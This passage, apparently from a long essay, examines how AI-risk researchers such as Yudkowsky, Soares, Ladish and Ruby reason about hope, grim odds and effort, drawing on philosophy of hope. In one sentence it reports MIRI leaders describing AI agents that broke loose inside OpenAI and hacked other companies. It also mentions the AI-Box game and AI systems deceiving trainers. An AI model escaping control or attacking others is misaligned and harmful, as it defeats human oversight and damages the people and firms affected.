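MIRI's researchers didn't agree on the odds either. In a survey Bensinger ran a year earlier, five of them put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. If the remainder is the chance that things go well, the most hopeful gave humanity 34% and the least hopeful 2%, a difference of almost five bits of log odds. Five replies are too few to establish what MIRI as a whole believed. But these colleagues had heard the same arguments, and their estimates differed by about as much as Yudkowsky hoped a handful of successful projects might improve the odds.

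In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance of building enough safeguards into advanced AI. According to Bensinger, he later put humanity's chance in double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. He lowered it when the political situation got worse and he came to think less of some of the people involved.

### MIRI after the post

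Yudkowsky had written that nobody would listen to those who understood the danger, and that the problem wasn't mainly social or political. But by the end of 2023, public opinion had become MIRI's best hope. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained in the 2024 strategy update that policymakers and the public had taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

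In response, MIRI made policy and communication its main work and continued technical research at lower priority. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Bourgon wrote that these efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

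The change is some evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that hope comes from unexpected places, since MIRI was able to use a surprise in a field where he had expected none. But it also shows that he was too confident about how people would react to warnings, which is one reason to treat his other estimates with care. A member of MIRI dissented in the update itself, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum expected MIRI to gain little political influence and put people off technical work.

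Yudkowsky didn't soften his account of the odds for these larger audiences. In his 2023 TED talk, according to *a transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he said that no hope had both been widely persuasive and stood up to sceptical examination, and that there was nothing resembling a real engineering plan for survival that he could criticise. The same year, in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, the podcast host Ryan Sean Adams asked him about a line Adams attributed to a MIRI director, "We've given up hope, but not the fight." Yet another podcast, Clearer Thinking, lists among the questions for an episode with Bourgon whether resignation is itself part of the danger. Critch's warning about self-fulfilling gloom would apply to a treaty too. MIRI partly answers it by campaigning while calling success very unlikely, but this depends on listeners hearing both parts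 of the message.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became an instant bestseller. Clara Collier, reviewing it for *Asterisk* magazine, complained that their conclusions had hardly moved since 2008, although the technology had changed completely and Yudkowsky had once doubted that today's methods would lead far. Duncan Sabien of MIRI replied that the type of technology was never central to the argument, which is about how powerful a system is and whether anybody can determine its goals. That defence is reasonable, but it means that fewer developments in AI could have changed Yudkowsky and Soares's minds, and an honest estimate of the odds has to be able to fall as well as rise.

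Sabien also called MIRI's research push of 2020 and 2021 absolutely the right bet because it had a chance of being amazing, although it produced essentially nothing. He thought MIRI's staff are "pretty calibrated" when they privately estimate a project's chance of working. He gave no figures, so outsiders can't check this.

By the book's first anniversary, MIRI's leaders sounded more like they were fighting than preparing to lose. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away a thousand electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and asked for "all hands on deck". They also described a bad year in which AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July.

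The odds they gave were still grim. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in October Soares thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left. He had stopped paying into his retirement account about a decade earlier. That decision will cost him a lot if he is wrong, so it is better evidence of his sincerity than any stated probability, though it doesn't show that his estimate is right.

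### Making plans without predicting success

Yudkowsky returned to the emotional side of the problem in December 2025 with *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, which gives three ways he copes with expecting the world to end. He doesn't want to play the character driven mad by approaching doom, because he finds it too clichéd. He remembers that the end of the world is not about him or his feelings. And he simply decides to stay sane.

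He explains the decision by describing how he sometimes gets out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few moments and lets the picture turn into the movement. He treats the picture as a plan, although it feels like a prediction, and he doesn't try to convince himself that he is more likely to get up than his past behaviour suggests. In the same way, he refuses to picture himself falling apart as the danger gets closer, but he doesn't claim to know that he won't fall apart.

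James's climber needed to believe that he would make the jump. On Yudkowsky's account, the climber could picture the leap clearly and commit to it while still thinking that his chance was 40%. Yudkowsky wants to keep questions of fact completely separate from the consequences of believing the answers, and he attacks "hyperstition", a fashionable name for trying to make things true by believing them. He admits that the method works for some people, because expecting it to work changes what they do, but he claims that they could get the same benefit without the false belief.

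Yudkowsky says several times that he doesn't expect his methods for staying sane to help almost anyone else, and the only evidence that he can stay sane himself is his own report. Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the essay, said that similar advice had helped him become less melodramatic about the risk. Another reader thought that avoiding obvious madness was the easy part. This reader said that people whose sense of purpose depends on the world outlasting them may not know what a sane response would be once they stop expecting that, and asked what Yudkowsky would tell them to do. Yudkowsky replied that their base plan could be to stay still and die quietly, which is already better than going mad, and that they could replace it as soon as they thought of something better.

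## The view that one should hope and play for the winning cases

Yudkowsky advised people not to set their hearts on survival, because they probably would not survive. Jeffrey Ladish accepted the grim odds for the sake of argument but thought this was bad advice for most people. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he called his strategy identical to Yudkowsky's and proposed only a different way of thinking about it.

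The idea comes from Magic: The Gathering, a game in which each player draws cards from a shuffled deck. Eli Rose pointed out that when good Magic players are far behind, they work out which cards could still win the game, however unlikely they are to turn up, and play so as to win if one does. Players in that position are tempted to limit the damage instead, but they will almost always lose that way.

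Imagine a card player who has this turn and one more before she loses. Her opponent has five points left, and the player's 30-card deck holds two cards that would each take away three. If she defends now, she loses anyway, with more of her own points left. If she attacks now, she takes away two points and wins if the next card she draws is one of those two. So she attacks as if the card were coming, while still thinking the chance of drawing it is about 7%.

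Ladish bases his claim that hope and long odds are compatible on this kind of player, who knows she will usually lose from here and keeps trying until the game is over. When he searched for the phrase "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives, and he imagined someone peaceful who had stopped fighting. He prefers to think about the glorious future humanity might have, which helps him get up in the morning, and he says he has "detached" his "grimometer" because it wasn't helping.

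In the comments on his post, Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him, somewhat confident that "playing to your outs" was useful for people like him, and not very confident that it was a better slogan in general. One reader suspected him of subtle denial. Another thought that people should face the likelihood of death while advanced AI still seemed some way off, so that they would not be panicking for the first time when a lucky opening appeared. A third had needed something like a period of mourning, but didn't want to work in that mood from hour to hour. This suggests using Yudkowsky's attitude when taking in the odds and Ladish's for day-to-day work.

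### Parts that have to work

Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky that people shouldn't rely on "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely assumptions they adopt because a plan is hopeless without them. But he distinguished these from things that must work for humanity to survive, and thought a person could reasonably work on one of those while expecting the others to fail.

Suppose a plan needs a method for detecting deception in AI systems, which has a 10% chance of working. It also needs a way to fix what the method finds (50%), a company that acts on the warnings (40%), rivals that hold back (30%) and enough time (50%). If these chances are independent, the chance of getting all of the last four is 3%. A researcher who raises the method's chance from 10% to 20% raises the plan's chance from 0.3% to 0.6%. That gain of 0.3 percentage points would save about 24 million of eight billion lives in expectation.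 If she takes the other four parts for granted, she will count a gain of 10 points, which is 33 times too large.

The exaggeration does no harm when she is choosing between two ways to build the detector, since it inflates both equally. She can also design the detector for a company that acts on warnings, because it would make no difference at any other company. Likewise, the card player was right to use her turn on an attack that was useless without the right card.

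This becomes a problem when she compares the detector with anything else. Raising the chance of fixing the problem from 50% to 60% would add only 0.06 points to the plan's chance of success, but someone who assumes the other parts will succeed would value it as highly as her own 10 points. Or suppose her work involves publishing a technique that also helps companies build dangerous systems sooner, which lowers humanity's chance of surviving by other routes by one point. She would think she had raised the chance of survival by nine points when she had lowered it by 0.7.

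Ladish's distinction is harder to draw than it looks, because every comfortable improbability is also something that has to work for the scheme that assumes it. The difference must be that a genuinely necessary part is needed on all or most routes to survival. If a second, independent plan also needs the detector and its other parts have a joint chance of 5%, the same improvement adds nearly 0.8 points rather than 0.3. Work on a part that many plans share is a better bet, and it depends less on any one set of favourable assumptions. But knowing that a part is necessary on every route would require a fairly complete list of the routes.

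### Nobody knows all the outs

Joe Collman, one of the first to comment, thought the main weakness of the comparison was that a Magic player knows what is in her deck, while in reality people know only the outs they have thought of. Those may not be real outs, and they may be a small share of the outs that exist, so people can ruin outs they never noticed. For example, if someone sees any delay in AI development as an out and assumes nothing else can work, many bad ways of causing a delay will look rational. Collman added that people can make this assumption unconsciously, just by never asking whether others have found, or will find, an approach they missed. He recommended that anyone who adopted Ladish's slogan first imagine somebody screaming at them that they will never know all their outs.

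Another commenter thought that outs were hard to identify even in games slightly more complicated than Magic. Sometimes one of a player's outs is that the next few turns will go less badly than she fears, in which case ordinary good play beats almost any gamble. The commenter concluded that if Ladish's advice amounts to learning more about the game, people should drop the slogan.

Ladish replied that finding outs was no harder than finding ways to increase dignity, and that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have found an out and played to it. He admitted that he didn't know of any. He was working on things that an out might require and hoping that somebody else would think of one. This is sensible, but much closer to his critics' advice than to the card player's attack, and it makes the difference between him and Yudkowsky look even smaller.

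The other main objection was that many people might play to their outs at once without coordinating. One commenter expected a hundred people without shared leadership to do "a bunch of random stuff that is often at cross-purposes". The thread itself contained some evidence for this. One reader's list of possible outs included a damaging AI accident that would frighten people into reining in research, and a new Luddite movement whose agitation would slow research down by ten years. Another reader wanted to offer Fields medallists and Nobel laureates the salaries of sports stars to work on alignment. A movement that made AI research disreputable might put off the people the salaries were meant to attract, and anyone counting on an accident has a reason not to prevent it.

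Ladish replied to the commenter who raised this problem that he had pointed to Yudkowsky's warning about comfortable improbabilities and thought that was enough. He also thought that people not trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than people coming up with dangerous ones. He may have been right in 2022, but his reply didn't address coordination, and the hundred people could all have good plans and still get in one another's way.

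Collman worried about dangerous plans because a few people could do great damage. Ladish answered that people drawn to rash, destructive schemes tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is only partly reassuring, since the attack fell far short of the cult's ambitions but still killed more than a dozen people. Ladish was also frustrated that readers expected him to warn against unethical behaviour. He compared this to having to say, in an essay on standing up to bullies, that one shouldn't murder them.

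A plan can offer someone's best chance of winning and still not be worth carrying out. In most games, any win is better than any loss, so a player with one slim chance should always take it. Outside games, a drastic step that causes a lot of suffering might be worth taking if it raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but might not be if the increase is only 0.02 points. One reader observed that Ladish's slogan gives the same instruction in both cases because it leaves out everything except winning. Ladish replies that most crazy or violent plans don't work, but this doesn't address a harmful plan that slightly improves the odds.

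One reader defended Yudkowsky's term, "dignity", as easier to judge than the chance of survival. When every plan seems to leave that chance at about 0%, people can't see which of two plans is better, but they may still be able to tell which is more dignified, meaning that it is what sane people who cared would do. The reader compared this to tidying a computer program without knowing where the bugs are, which helps with bugs nobody has found, just as general preparation helps with outs nobody has found. Whether people really judge dignity more accurately than survival is an open question, which the reader called the crux.

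### Assuming that alignment is easy

Other people later used "playing their outs" to describe something Ladish had warned against, acting as if alignment were easy because everyone was doomed if it was hard. A LessWrong writer urged them not to give up on the hard version, the problem of keeping powerful AI agents from pursuing goals of their own, which the writer was working on. The writer compared working on the easy and hard worlds by multiplying the probability of each by how much good people could do in it. The writer thought the hard world was likely enough, and their own plan for it workable enough, to carry on.

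The calculation is sound as long as "how much good" means how much the work would change. People who bet on the easy world often point out that they can't do much if alignment is hard, but they may not be able to do much if it is easy either, because humanity may survive without them. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that alignment is hard and a 30% chance that it is easy. If it is hard, her work would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. If it is easy, that chance is already 95%, and she could add half a point. Working on the hard version is then worth 0.7 points and working on the easy one 0.15. The comparison could go the other way if the easy world were still dangerous, so she has to look at both worlds, and she can't judge where she can help by which one is depressing.

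Some people who replied were not betting on unlikely cases. One said that alignment didn't look hard, because systems trained only to predict text seemed to learn robust ideas of human values. Another answered that an AI obsessed with making paperclips would also understand what people want, but would not share those goals. A third replied that understanding still matters, because if a system already represents human values, it may be simpler for training to connect them to the system's behaviour than to produce a system that deceives its trainers.

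These commenters were arguing about evidence, and new evidence about how AI systems behave could settle much of their disagreement. It wouldn't settle an argument with someone who assumes that alignment is easy because the alternative is hopeless, so it is worth asking anyone who claims to be playing to an out what probability they give it.

### What philosophers mean by hope

Ladish assumed that a person can hope for something while thinking it very unlikely. Most philosophers agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard account, which R. S. Downie and J. P. Day defended in the 1960s, is that hoping for something means wanting it and thinking it possible but not certain. Day allowed any degree of probability, "however small". On this account, the researcher who gives her plan a 0.3% chance of success can hope it works without raising that estimate.

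The account is too thin, because two people can want the same thing equally and give it the same chance, yet one may hope for it while the other despairs. It also doesn't explain why hope sometimes keeps people going when the odds are terrible. Adrienne Martin imagines two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who have joined an early trial of an experimental drug. Both want very much to be cured, and both know that the drug has less than a 1% chance of curing them. (Real patients in such trials often express much higher expectations, whatever they have been told.) Bess's hope that she will be in that 1% keeps her going, while Alan thinks mainly about how small the chance is, so something other than desire and probability must separate them.

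Luc Bovens thinks that hoping for something also involves spending some time picturing what it would be like. In *Hope*, Bovens (2021) describes a fan who would love Lana Del Rey to play in their town and thinks she might, but who isn't hoping for a concert because they hardly ever think about it. Picturing what they hope for gives people a rest from their troubles, strengthens their resolve and leads them to think about how they could get it. Ladish's daydreams about the future fit this account well. One objection is that Alan can picture a cure as vividly as Bess and feel worse for it. The philosopher Andrew Chignell suggests that hopeful people focus on the outcome as possible, while despairing people focus on it as improbable.

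Bovens separates hoping from being hopeful. A relative of someone who is seriously ill may at first assume that all will be well. As the test results get worse, she may say that she is still hoping but no longer hopeful. She still wants a recovery, thinks it possible and imagines it, but no longer assumes it will happen. Much of the quarrel over hope in AI safety would be easier to follow if people said which they meant. Ladish asks people only to hope, while Yudkowsky worries mainly about people who need to be hopeful.

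But Bovens also thinks that hoping makes wishful thinking much harder to resist. He suggests that people who picture something vividly enough may confuse the picture with reality. They may also learn that hope improves the odds in some cases and assume that it does so in all. Hoping to jump a creek makes success more likely, but hoping for sunshine at a picnic doesn't. A researcher's plan usually contains both kinds of case. In the five-part example, her hope might help her build the detector, but it won't make the rival companies hold back.

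Bovens also sees hope as a remedy for excessive caution. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered his colleagues a coin toss that paid $200 for heads and cost $100 for tails. One refused a single toss but would have accepted a hundred, where the chance of losing money overall is less than one in 2,000. Bovens thinks people should take good gambles even once, and that hope helps them do so by drawing their attention to what they might win. Someone who spends a career on a 1% chance can't repeat the gamble a hundred times, but in a sense a field can. If a hundred researchers each took on an independent project with a 1% chance of success, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

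In Martin's own solution, a hopeful person treats her desire as a reason for doing hopeful things, as Stonestreet explains in *How We Hope*, a review of Martin's 2014 book of the same name. The Stanford encyclopedia divides this into two steps. Bess treats the 1% chance as good enough to permit some activities, like imagining a cure or organising her days around the treatment, and she treats her wish for a cure as a reason to do them. Alan gives the drug the same chance but doesn't treat it that way. Critics reply that Martin's account makes it hard to understand how people sometimes hope even when they think they shouldn't.

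Still, this account is the most useful of these for long-shot work, because it turns the decision into a question people can argue about. The researcher has to decide whether a 0.3% chance is good enough to justify these particular activities, given what else she could do and what harm they might cause, rather than whether it feels like a lot. That chance can justify spending a year on the detector without justifying the publication of a dangerous technique. Martin thinks hope is rational as long as it promotes the person's ends, but some other philosophers add that the outcome must reach some minimum probability. If those philosophers are right, very long shots might be worth working on but not rational to hope for.

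Catherine Rioux addresses a related puzzle. People who commit to a difficult goal usually have plenty of evidence that they will fail. If a serious decision requires believing that one will carry it out, then many of life's most important decisions require belief against the evidence. Rioux argues that hope can replace this belief, and can motivate and justify the actions that make up serious commitment. On her view, a researcher could commit fully to a plan without even believing that she will see it through.

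People who, like Ladish, don't know of any outs face a different problem. Charles Snyder's theory of hope, the most influential in psychology, defines hope partly by a person's sense that there are routes to the goal. By that definition, someone who sees no route has little hope. The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes "radical hope", a sense that something good will emerge, which survives the loss of every particular hope. Yudkowsky's advice to be ready for some miracle, without betting on a specific one, leaves room for this kind of hope, though he would insist on estimating the probability of a good outcome.

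### Acting as if the odds were better

Philip Pettit's account is the hardest to reconcile with honest odds. Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, starts from the common advice that people renovating a house should plan on paying $110,000 if the builder quotes $100,000. They may still believe the quote, but they put that belief "offline" when they choose the furniture, because running out of money would be so bad. Pettit thinks serious hope works the same way, with a different danger. People who think something they want is unlikely may lose heart and stop trying, or their confidence may rise and fall with every piece of news. To prevent this, they act as if it were going to happen or had a good chance of happening.

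Many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they try less hard, which reduces the chance further. Pettit thinks that if they put their hope in success, they can give it "the 10 percent chance it really has". James's climber had to believe he could make the jump, but Pettit's version of him would only have to jump as if he believed it. Pettit denies that this is self-deception, since people can openly admit what they are doing and why.

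Martin objects that hopeful people usually see themselves as taking the chances as they are and considering them good enough to try, not as acting as if the chances were better. Cheshire Calhoun, who shares the objection, thinks they are motivated by a felt idea of the future that includes success, which they can have without planning on success. This resembles how Yudkowsky gets out of bed, by picturing himself getting up without predicting that he will.

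Another objection is that false estimates do harm mainly through the decisions people base on them, and someone who acts as if the odds were better will make the same decisions as someone who believes they are. Hope in Pettit's sense can therefore do the same harm, even though the hopeful person's credence stays honest. In the five-part example, a researcher could truthfully tell everyone that her plan has a 0.3% chance, act as if the other four parts were going to work, and publish the dangerous technique. She would do as much damage as if she believed those parts would work.

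The comparison with the builder makes this look safer than it is. Adding $10,000 to a quote of $100,000 raises the figure by a tenth, and if the caution proves unnecessary, the owner has bought a cheaper sofa than she could afford. Going from 0.3% to "a good chance", say 30%, multiplies the figure by a hundred. Pettit also values keeping the assumption steady, and would have the owner ignore news that a material has become cheaper. A patient who doesn't want to hear the survival statistics again may be wise in the same way, and Pettit defends such refusals. But one of a researcher's main jobs is to find evidence that the plan is failing.

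We can keep what is valuable in Pettit's account by limiting the pretence to effort. At 0.3%, the researcher may feel that there is no point in another afternoon of work, although the work is worth millions of lives in expectation. Acting that afternoon as if the plan had a good chance corrects this mistaken feeling, and she does what the honest figure already supports. She should go back to the honest figure when she decides whether to switch plans, what to publish or what to tell a company. This takes some discipline, because she has to notice which kind of decision she is making, and the habit of acting hopefully doesn't stop by itself.

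Pettit also thinks that groups depend on this kind of hope. People will do their share only if they feel fairly sure that others will too, and the evidence about other people is rarely good enough. So they ceremonially agree to act as if everyone will contribute and the joint effort will succeed. The researcher building the detector needs something like this from whoever is working on the other four parts, and an agreed plan would also stop a hundred people from playing to a hundred different outs. Pettit says that groups fall apart when members stop acting on the shared assumption and return to their private, usually less hopeful beliefs. The assumption governs only what members do, so they can all know the real odds, but anyone who mentions those odds during the work may look like the first to abandon it.

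## The view that effort should not depend on the odds

Pettit's hopeful person works hard by acting as if the odds were better than they are. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks people can work just as hard without pretending, because their mood and effort don't have to depend on the chance of success.

### Mood and the state of the world

Soares writes that many people seem to carry a "grim-o-meter" that measures how bad the world is, and that they think they ought to keep it accurate. They grow a little grimmer when they hear of an earthquake, and feel guilty if the grimness wears off too soon. (Ladish borrowed the word when he said he had detached his own.) Soares compares these people to the detective in a film about a kidnapped child, who clenches his jaw harder as the danger grows and relaxes only when the child is safe.

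Soares thinks a mood cannot track the state of the world, because a person has perhaps seven to twelve levels of grimness, while the world contains billions of lives and a possible future of enormous size. A mood that matched all this would either stay at its maximum for good or jump about in response to distant events. He suggests that grimness should instead follow the work at hand, rising when the work gets hard and falling when there is a chance to rest. On this view, someone can look at what is wrong with the world, resolve to act, and then go on a picnic and enjoy it.

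The expected-value argument holds that effort, like mood, need not depend on the odds. If one researcher's year of work raises a plan's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and a second researcher's year raises another plan's from 60% to 61%, the two years are worth the same. Both researchers have equal reason to work, although the first will almost certainly fail. Low odds justify less effort only when they are a sign that the effort would raise the chance of success by less.

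Soares has also described how he keeps going while unsure of nearly everything, by being confident in how he proceeds rather than in the result. Friends told him he seemed very certain of himself, which puzzled him, because he was usually the first to offer probabilities and list flaws in his own reasoning. He decided that he responds to each doubt with confidence one level up, and calls this "confidence all the way up". If he is unsure of a claim, he relies on his analysis. If he doubts the analysis, he relies on his way of reasoning, and behind that on friends and safeguards that should catch his mistakes. He doesn't fully trust any of these either, and accepts that if they all let him down, he will fail and die.

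Soares says that when other people hit a hard question and feel sure they can't answer it, they produce nothing. He would rather produce several bad answers and learn from what is wrong with them, which seems a good habit for a field with few good answers. His evidence is that eight of the ten most competent people he had met seemed to share it. But he picked them for their competence, so he can't say how many people with the same habit failed. The habit also helps more with uncertainty than with bad news. Someone who has checked her analysis and is fairly sure her plan will fail gets no comfort from trusting her reasoning. She can still adopt Soares's willingness to say "then I fail" and carry on.

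### Intending to win

Honest pessimism can make it easy to settle for too little. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Trying to Try*, noticed that a person who says "I'm going to flip that switch" normally means that she will look for the plan most likely to leave the switch flipped. She isn't claiming certainty, since no plan is certain to work. If she says that she will *try* to flip it, her goal may become just making an attempt, which almost any effort achieves, in the way that buying a lottery ticket counts as trying to make a million dollars.

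Long-shot researchers are especially exposed to this. Nobody asks many questions when a plan fails as everyone expected, so a researcher can run two easy experiments a year, report the negative results truthfully, and never hear a complaint.

One reader objected that saying "I will do X" without a high chance of success feels like dishonest overconfidence. Yudkowsky's account of ordinary speech resolves this objection only if the listener understands the sentence the same way. A company deciding whether to rely on a safety method may take "we are going to solve this" as a forecast. Another reader defended trying, because he had tried to become a historian and failed, then tried to become a mathematician and succeeded. He thought it would have been foolish to put everything he had into history. A modest attempt is a sensible way to find out whether a plan deserves more effort.

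Soares turned the same idea into an exercise. In *There is no try*, he suggests going without the word "try" for a few weeks. A person who says "I'm trying to solve this math problem" already has failure in mind. Another might say that she is following a promising line, has two more to follow if it leads nowhere, and will then ask for help. She knows what to do next whatever happens, and her answer would be just as honest if her chances were 1%, because it makes no claim about them.

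Yudkowsky asked for much more a week later, in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* People usually call a problem impossible because they see no way to solve it, and he tells them to set out to solve it anyway. He also tells them not to talk themselves into expecting success. He thinks that would gain them nothing, because they might then put in little effort and trust the universe to be fair. He wants them to remember every reason why they can't succeed, since people who forget those reasons seize on the first bad solution.

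His example is a game he called the AI-Box Experiment. He played an AI shut inside a computer, and another person decided whether to let it out, winning money if they refused. He won the first two games. When people offered him thousands of dollars to play again, he played three more, winning the first and losing the next two. He had made a desperate effort, and losing wrecked him for that day and the next. He stopped because he disliked the person he was becoming. He advises readers to save this kind of effort for very special occasions, so his advice doesn't support working this way through a whole career spent on a long shot.

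Yudkowsky also avoids the question of odds in the post. He writes that people who believe they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard, and that he doesn't know how to put a probability on his own success in building a safe AI, because the estimate would depend too heavily on his choices and on unknowns. He kept up his effort by leaving the question open. Someone who already gives her plan a 1% chance believes she will fail, so she can't follow this advice as written. By 2022 Yudkowsky had come to expect failure himself, and he reported trying a little less hard.

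### Deceiving one's own intuitions

Soares once thought he needed false beliefs to work at full strength. His *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014) starts from the observation that people can't simply decide how motivated to be. A musician who practises only to become famous cuts corners, while one who loves the music for its own sake plays in every spare hour, so a musician who wants fame would do better to make the music itself the goal.

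He then recommends keeping useful falsehoods in a sealed-off part of the mind. He thought it fairly probable that he could eventually understand any idea another human had understood, but when he felt out of his depth he treated this as certain. He also told himself that his willpower never ran out, although he had written about how it did. This stopped him from mistaking the first twinge of boredom for exhaustion, and he found that it worked better than telling himself, more accurately, that his willpower had not run out yet.

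Soares went further with AI, training his intuitions to expect a hard limit of 15 years before "unfriendly" AI, meaning a powerful system whose goals conflict with human ones. His considered view was that this was one danger among several and probably decades away, but the false deadline helped him specialise. Suppose the world ought to put 30% of its effort into one problem and 25% into another. Having some people work only on the first is more efficient than having everybody divide their time, but a person whose intuitions rate the two problems nearly equal will keep switching between them. Soares also saw the deadline as a remedy for scope insensitivity, because it made him feel stakes he had only calculated.

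This kind of self-deception made the world look worse, while most of the self-deception that people worry about in this field is comforting. Soares warned that it could cause guilt, intense stress and a great deal of inner conflict. He thought he could manage it because he was in a good state of mind and could reverse it. He did not generally recommend it.

Critics doubt that anyone can keep such a belief away from decisions it should not affect. The deadline was supposed to affect only how hard a person worked, but nothing kept it from affecting other choices, since Soares himself says that intuitions are in charge whenever a person isn't paying attention. Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance to dangerous AI arriving within 15 years and a 70% chance to its taking more than 20. A quick project would add half a percentage point to humanity's chance of survival in either case. A slow one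 would take 20 years and add a full point if there is time to finish it, so it is worth 0.7 points in expectation. If she feels in her gut that she has only 15 years, the slow project will seem worthless and she will pick the quick one, giving up 0.2 points, or 16 million lives in expectation.

A false belief that someone tries to confine to certain situations can still spread beyond them. One reader suggested confining such a belief by tying it to an object, such as an amulet, that a person wears only when using the belief. Another said he had pretended certain things about how to take a polite rejection and had, over time, come to believe them. He asked what harm this had done him, and there may have been none. But a researcher who came to believe in her detector this way would have lost her honest estimate of it. A commenter elsewhere on the forum said that a golfer can safely think he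 is the best in the world, but a neurosurgeon or somebody programming a safe AI should not.

The false beliefs may also have been unnecessary. A commenter who had once used such techniques on other people, and had given them up, thought the musician improves because she stops turning her attention to her distant goal while she plays. She can attend to the music and still remember why she is playing it. Soares later added a note disowning the essay and saying that people can get all of its benefits without compromising the accuracy of their beliefs. The note gives no method, though his advice on mood and confidence probably shows the kind he had in mind.

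It is hard to know afterwards how a trained feeling has affected a person's judgment. In 2014 Soares's explicit estimate was in decades, and by October 2026 he thought humanity more likely than not had under ten years. AI progress gives ample reason for the change, but neither he nor anyone else could easily show that the deadline he had trained himself to feel played no part in it.

### Keeping the belief and the feeling

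Ruby (2025), in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, rejects adopting beliefs for their effects. He thinks humanity is in danger because too many people believe what is pleasant and convenient, and he doesn't intend to join them by believing in plans that make little sense. When he wrote the guide, three years after his *Quick Guide*, he had just become a father and expected that everyone he valued would probably die within a decade or two. He compares this expectation to loving someone with a terminal illness, except that everybody has the illness.

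Ruby applies the same rule to attention, because someone who believes in doom but never thinks about it is hardly better off than someone who doesn't believe in it. He thinks feelings should change because a person's beliefs have become truer or because the world has improved. He allows remembering good things alongside bad ones, as in a gratitude diary, but rules out deceiving oneself and filling one's days with distractions. That leaves a lot of misery, and Ruby makes room for it, an approach he takes from acceptance and commitment therapy and related treatments. He thinks that people can tolerate almost any emotion, that they can feel several at once, and that fighting a painful one usually makes it worse. He accepts the feeling without accepting the situation, and then pursues whatever value is left, just as someone who lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire would not burn the last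 thousand.

Despair can be comfortable too. Ruby notes that people sometimes prefer a certain bad outcome to an uncertain one that is less bad, and he feels tempted to raise his own estimate of doom just to know where he stands. Bad news also hurts less when someone already expects the worst, and depression makes every forecast darker. Ruby wonders whether the chance that things go well is 3% or 5%, and says he doesn't know enough to rule that out. One commenter could not justify a probability of doom above 90% or 95%, but said nine-to-one odds of doom already felt like a fact.

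Soares's false deadline breaks Ruby's rules because Soares trained himself to feel something his beliefs did not support. They disagree less about the grim-o-meter. Soares thinks it is useless to feel bad in proportion to the state of the world. Ruby thinks the feeling is appropriate, so he would still go on Soares's picnic but let the thought of doom spoil it a little. He wants the feeling to lift only because the world has got better.

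Ruby also lets his effort vary. He thinks it makes sense to work harder when hope is clear and the work has traction, and to sacrifice less of the present when there is neither. He borrows Oliver Habryka's image of a person's possible selves trading across different worlds, in which those whose work makes a large difference work harder and those whose work makes little difference spend more time on their hobbies. This fits the expected-value argument, because the self facing 1% odds may still be the one whose work changes the most.

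Few people can think about doom all the time. In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah describes living in a fast world with only a few years left and a slow one in which a wasted day doesn't matter. She can bear the fast world for minutes or hours before her mind returns to the slow one, which she calls a form of denial. Ruby counts this as breaking his rule against looking away, though elsewhere he is less sure. He sees nothing wrong with setting the fear aside for a few hours, but thinks always avoiding it is a mistake.

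One commenter thought Ruby had the opposite problem, and that his guide sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mental rituals for keeping up a belief in doom. They suggested that Ruby privately spend a few minutes entertaining the thought that the chance of doom was close to zero. Ruby does recommend exposure therapy for people who can think of nothing but doom, but he means exposure to the painful thoughts. He admits that he will probably think about doom too much for his own good, and accepts this because he thinks nearly everybody else does so too little.

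### Resolving to do what one will probably fail at

The puzzle that Rioux answers with hope also arises in everyday promises and resolutions. People who resolve to stop smoking, or promise to stay married for life, often know that many others have failed. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić asks how they can be sincere. Drawing on Jean-Paul Sartre, he argues that a person need not treat her own conduct as something to predict. When an action is up to her and she has good reason to do it, she settles whether she will do it by deciding. She can then rationally believe that she will, even though a stranger who knew only the statistics would bet against her.

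Marušić's argument applies to only part of a long-shot plan. Suppose a researcher's plan has a 1% chance of success because there is a 40% chance that she will stick with it for five years and, if she does, a 2.5% chance that it works. His argument lets her treat the five years as decided, which raises her estimate to 2.5%. She can't go further, because deciding settles only what she does herself. She can sincerely resolve to do the work and can aim at success, but she would be wrong to believe that she will succeed. The argument would help a long shot much more if the main danger were that its supporters would give up.

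Even where the argument applies, it is awkward for anyone who values calibration. If someone makes ten hard resolutions, believes she will keep each one, and keeps three, she was wrong seven times. Marušić can reply that she was deciding, not predicting. But a funder who must plan around her five years needs a prediction, so she should be ready to give the 40% estimate as well. Yudkowsky's way of getting out of bed avoids this problem because it involves no prediction.

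In "Grit" (2019), Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue that people often abandon long projects because failures along the way destroy their confidence. They accept that those failures are real evidence, but evidence doesn't determine exactly when a reasonable person must change her mind. Someone with a demanding goal may reasonably ask for more evidence than an onlooker would before she concludes that she can't reach it. She must still be willing to reach that conclusion eventually, so the argument doesn't defend a person whom no failure could persuade.

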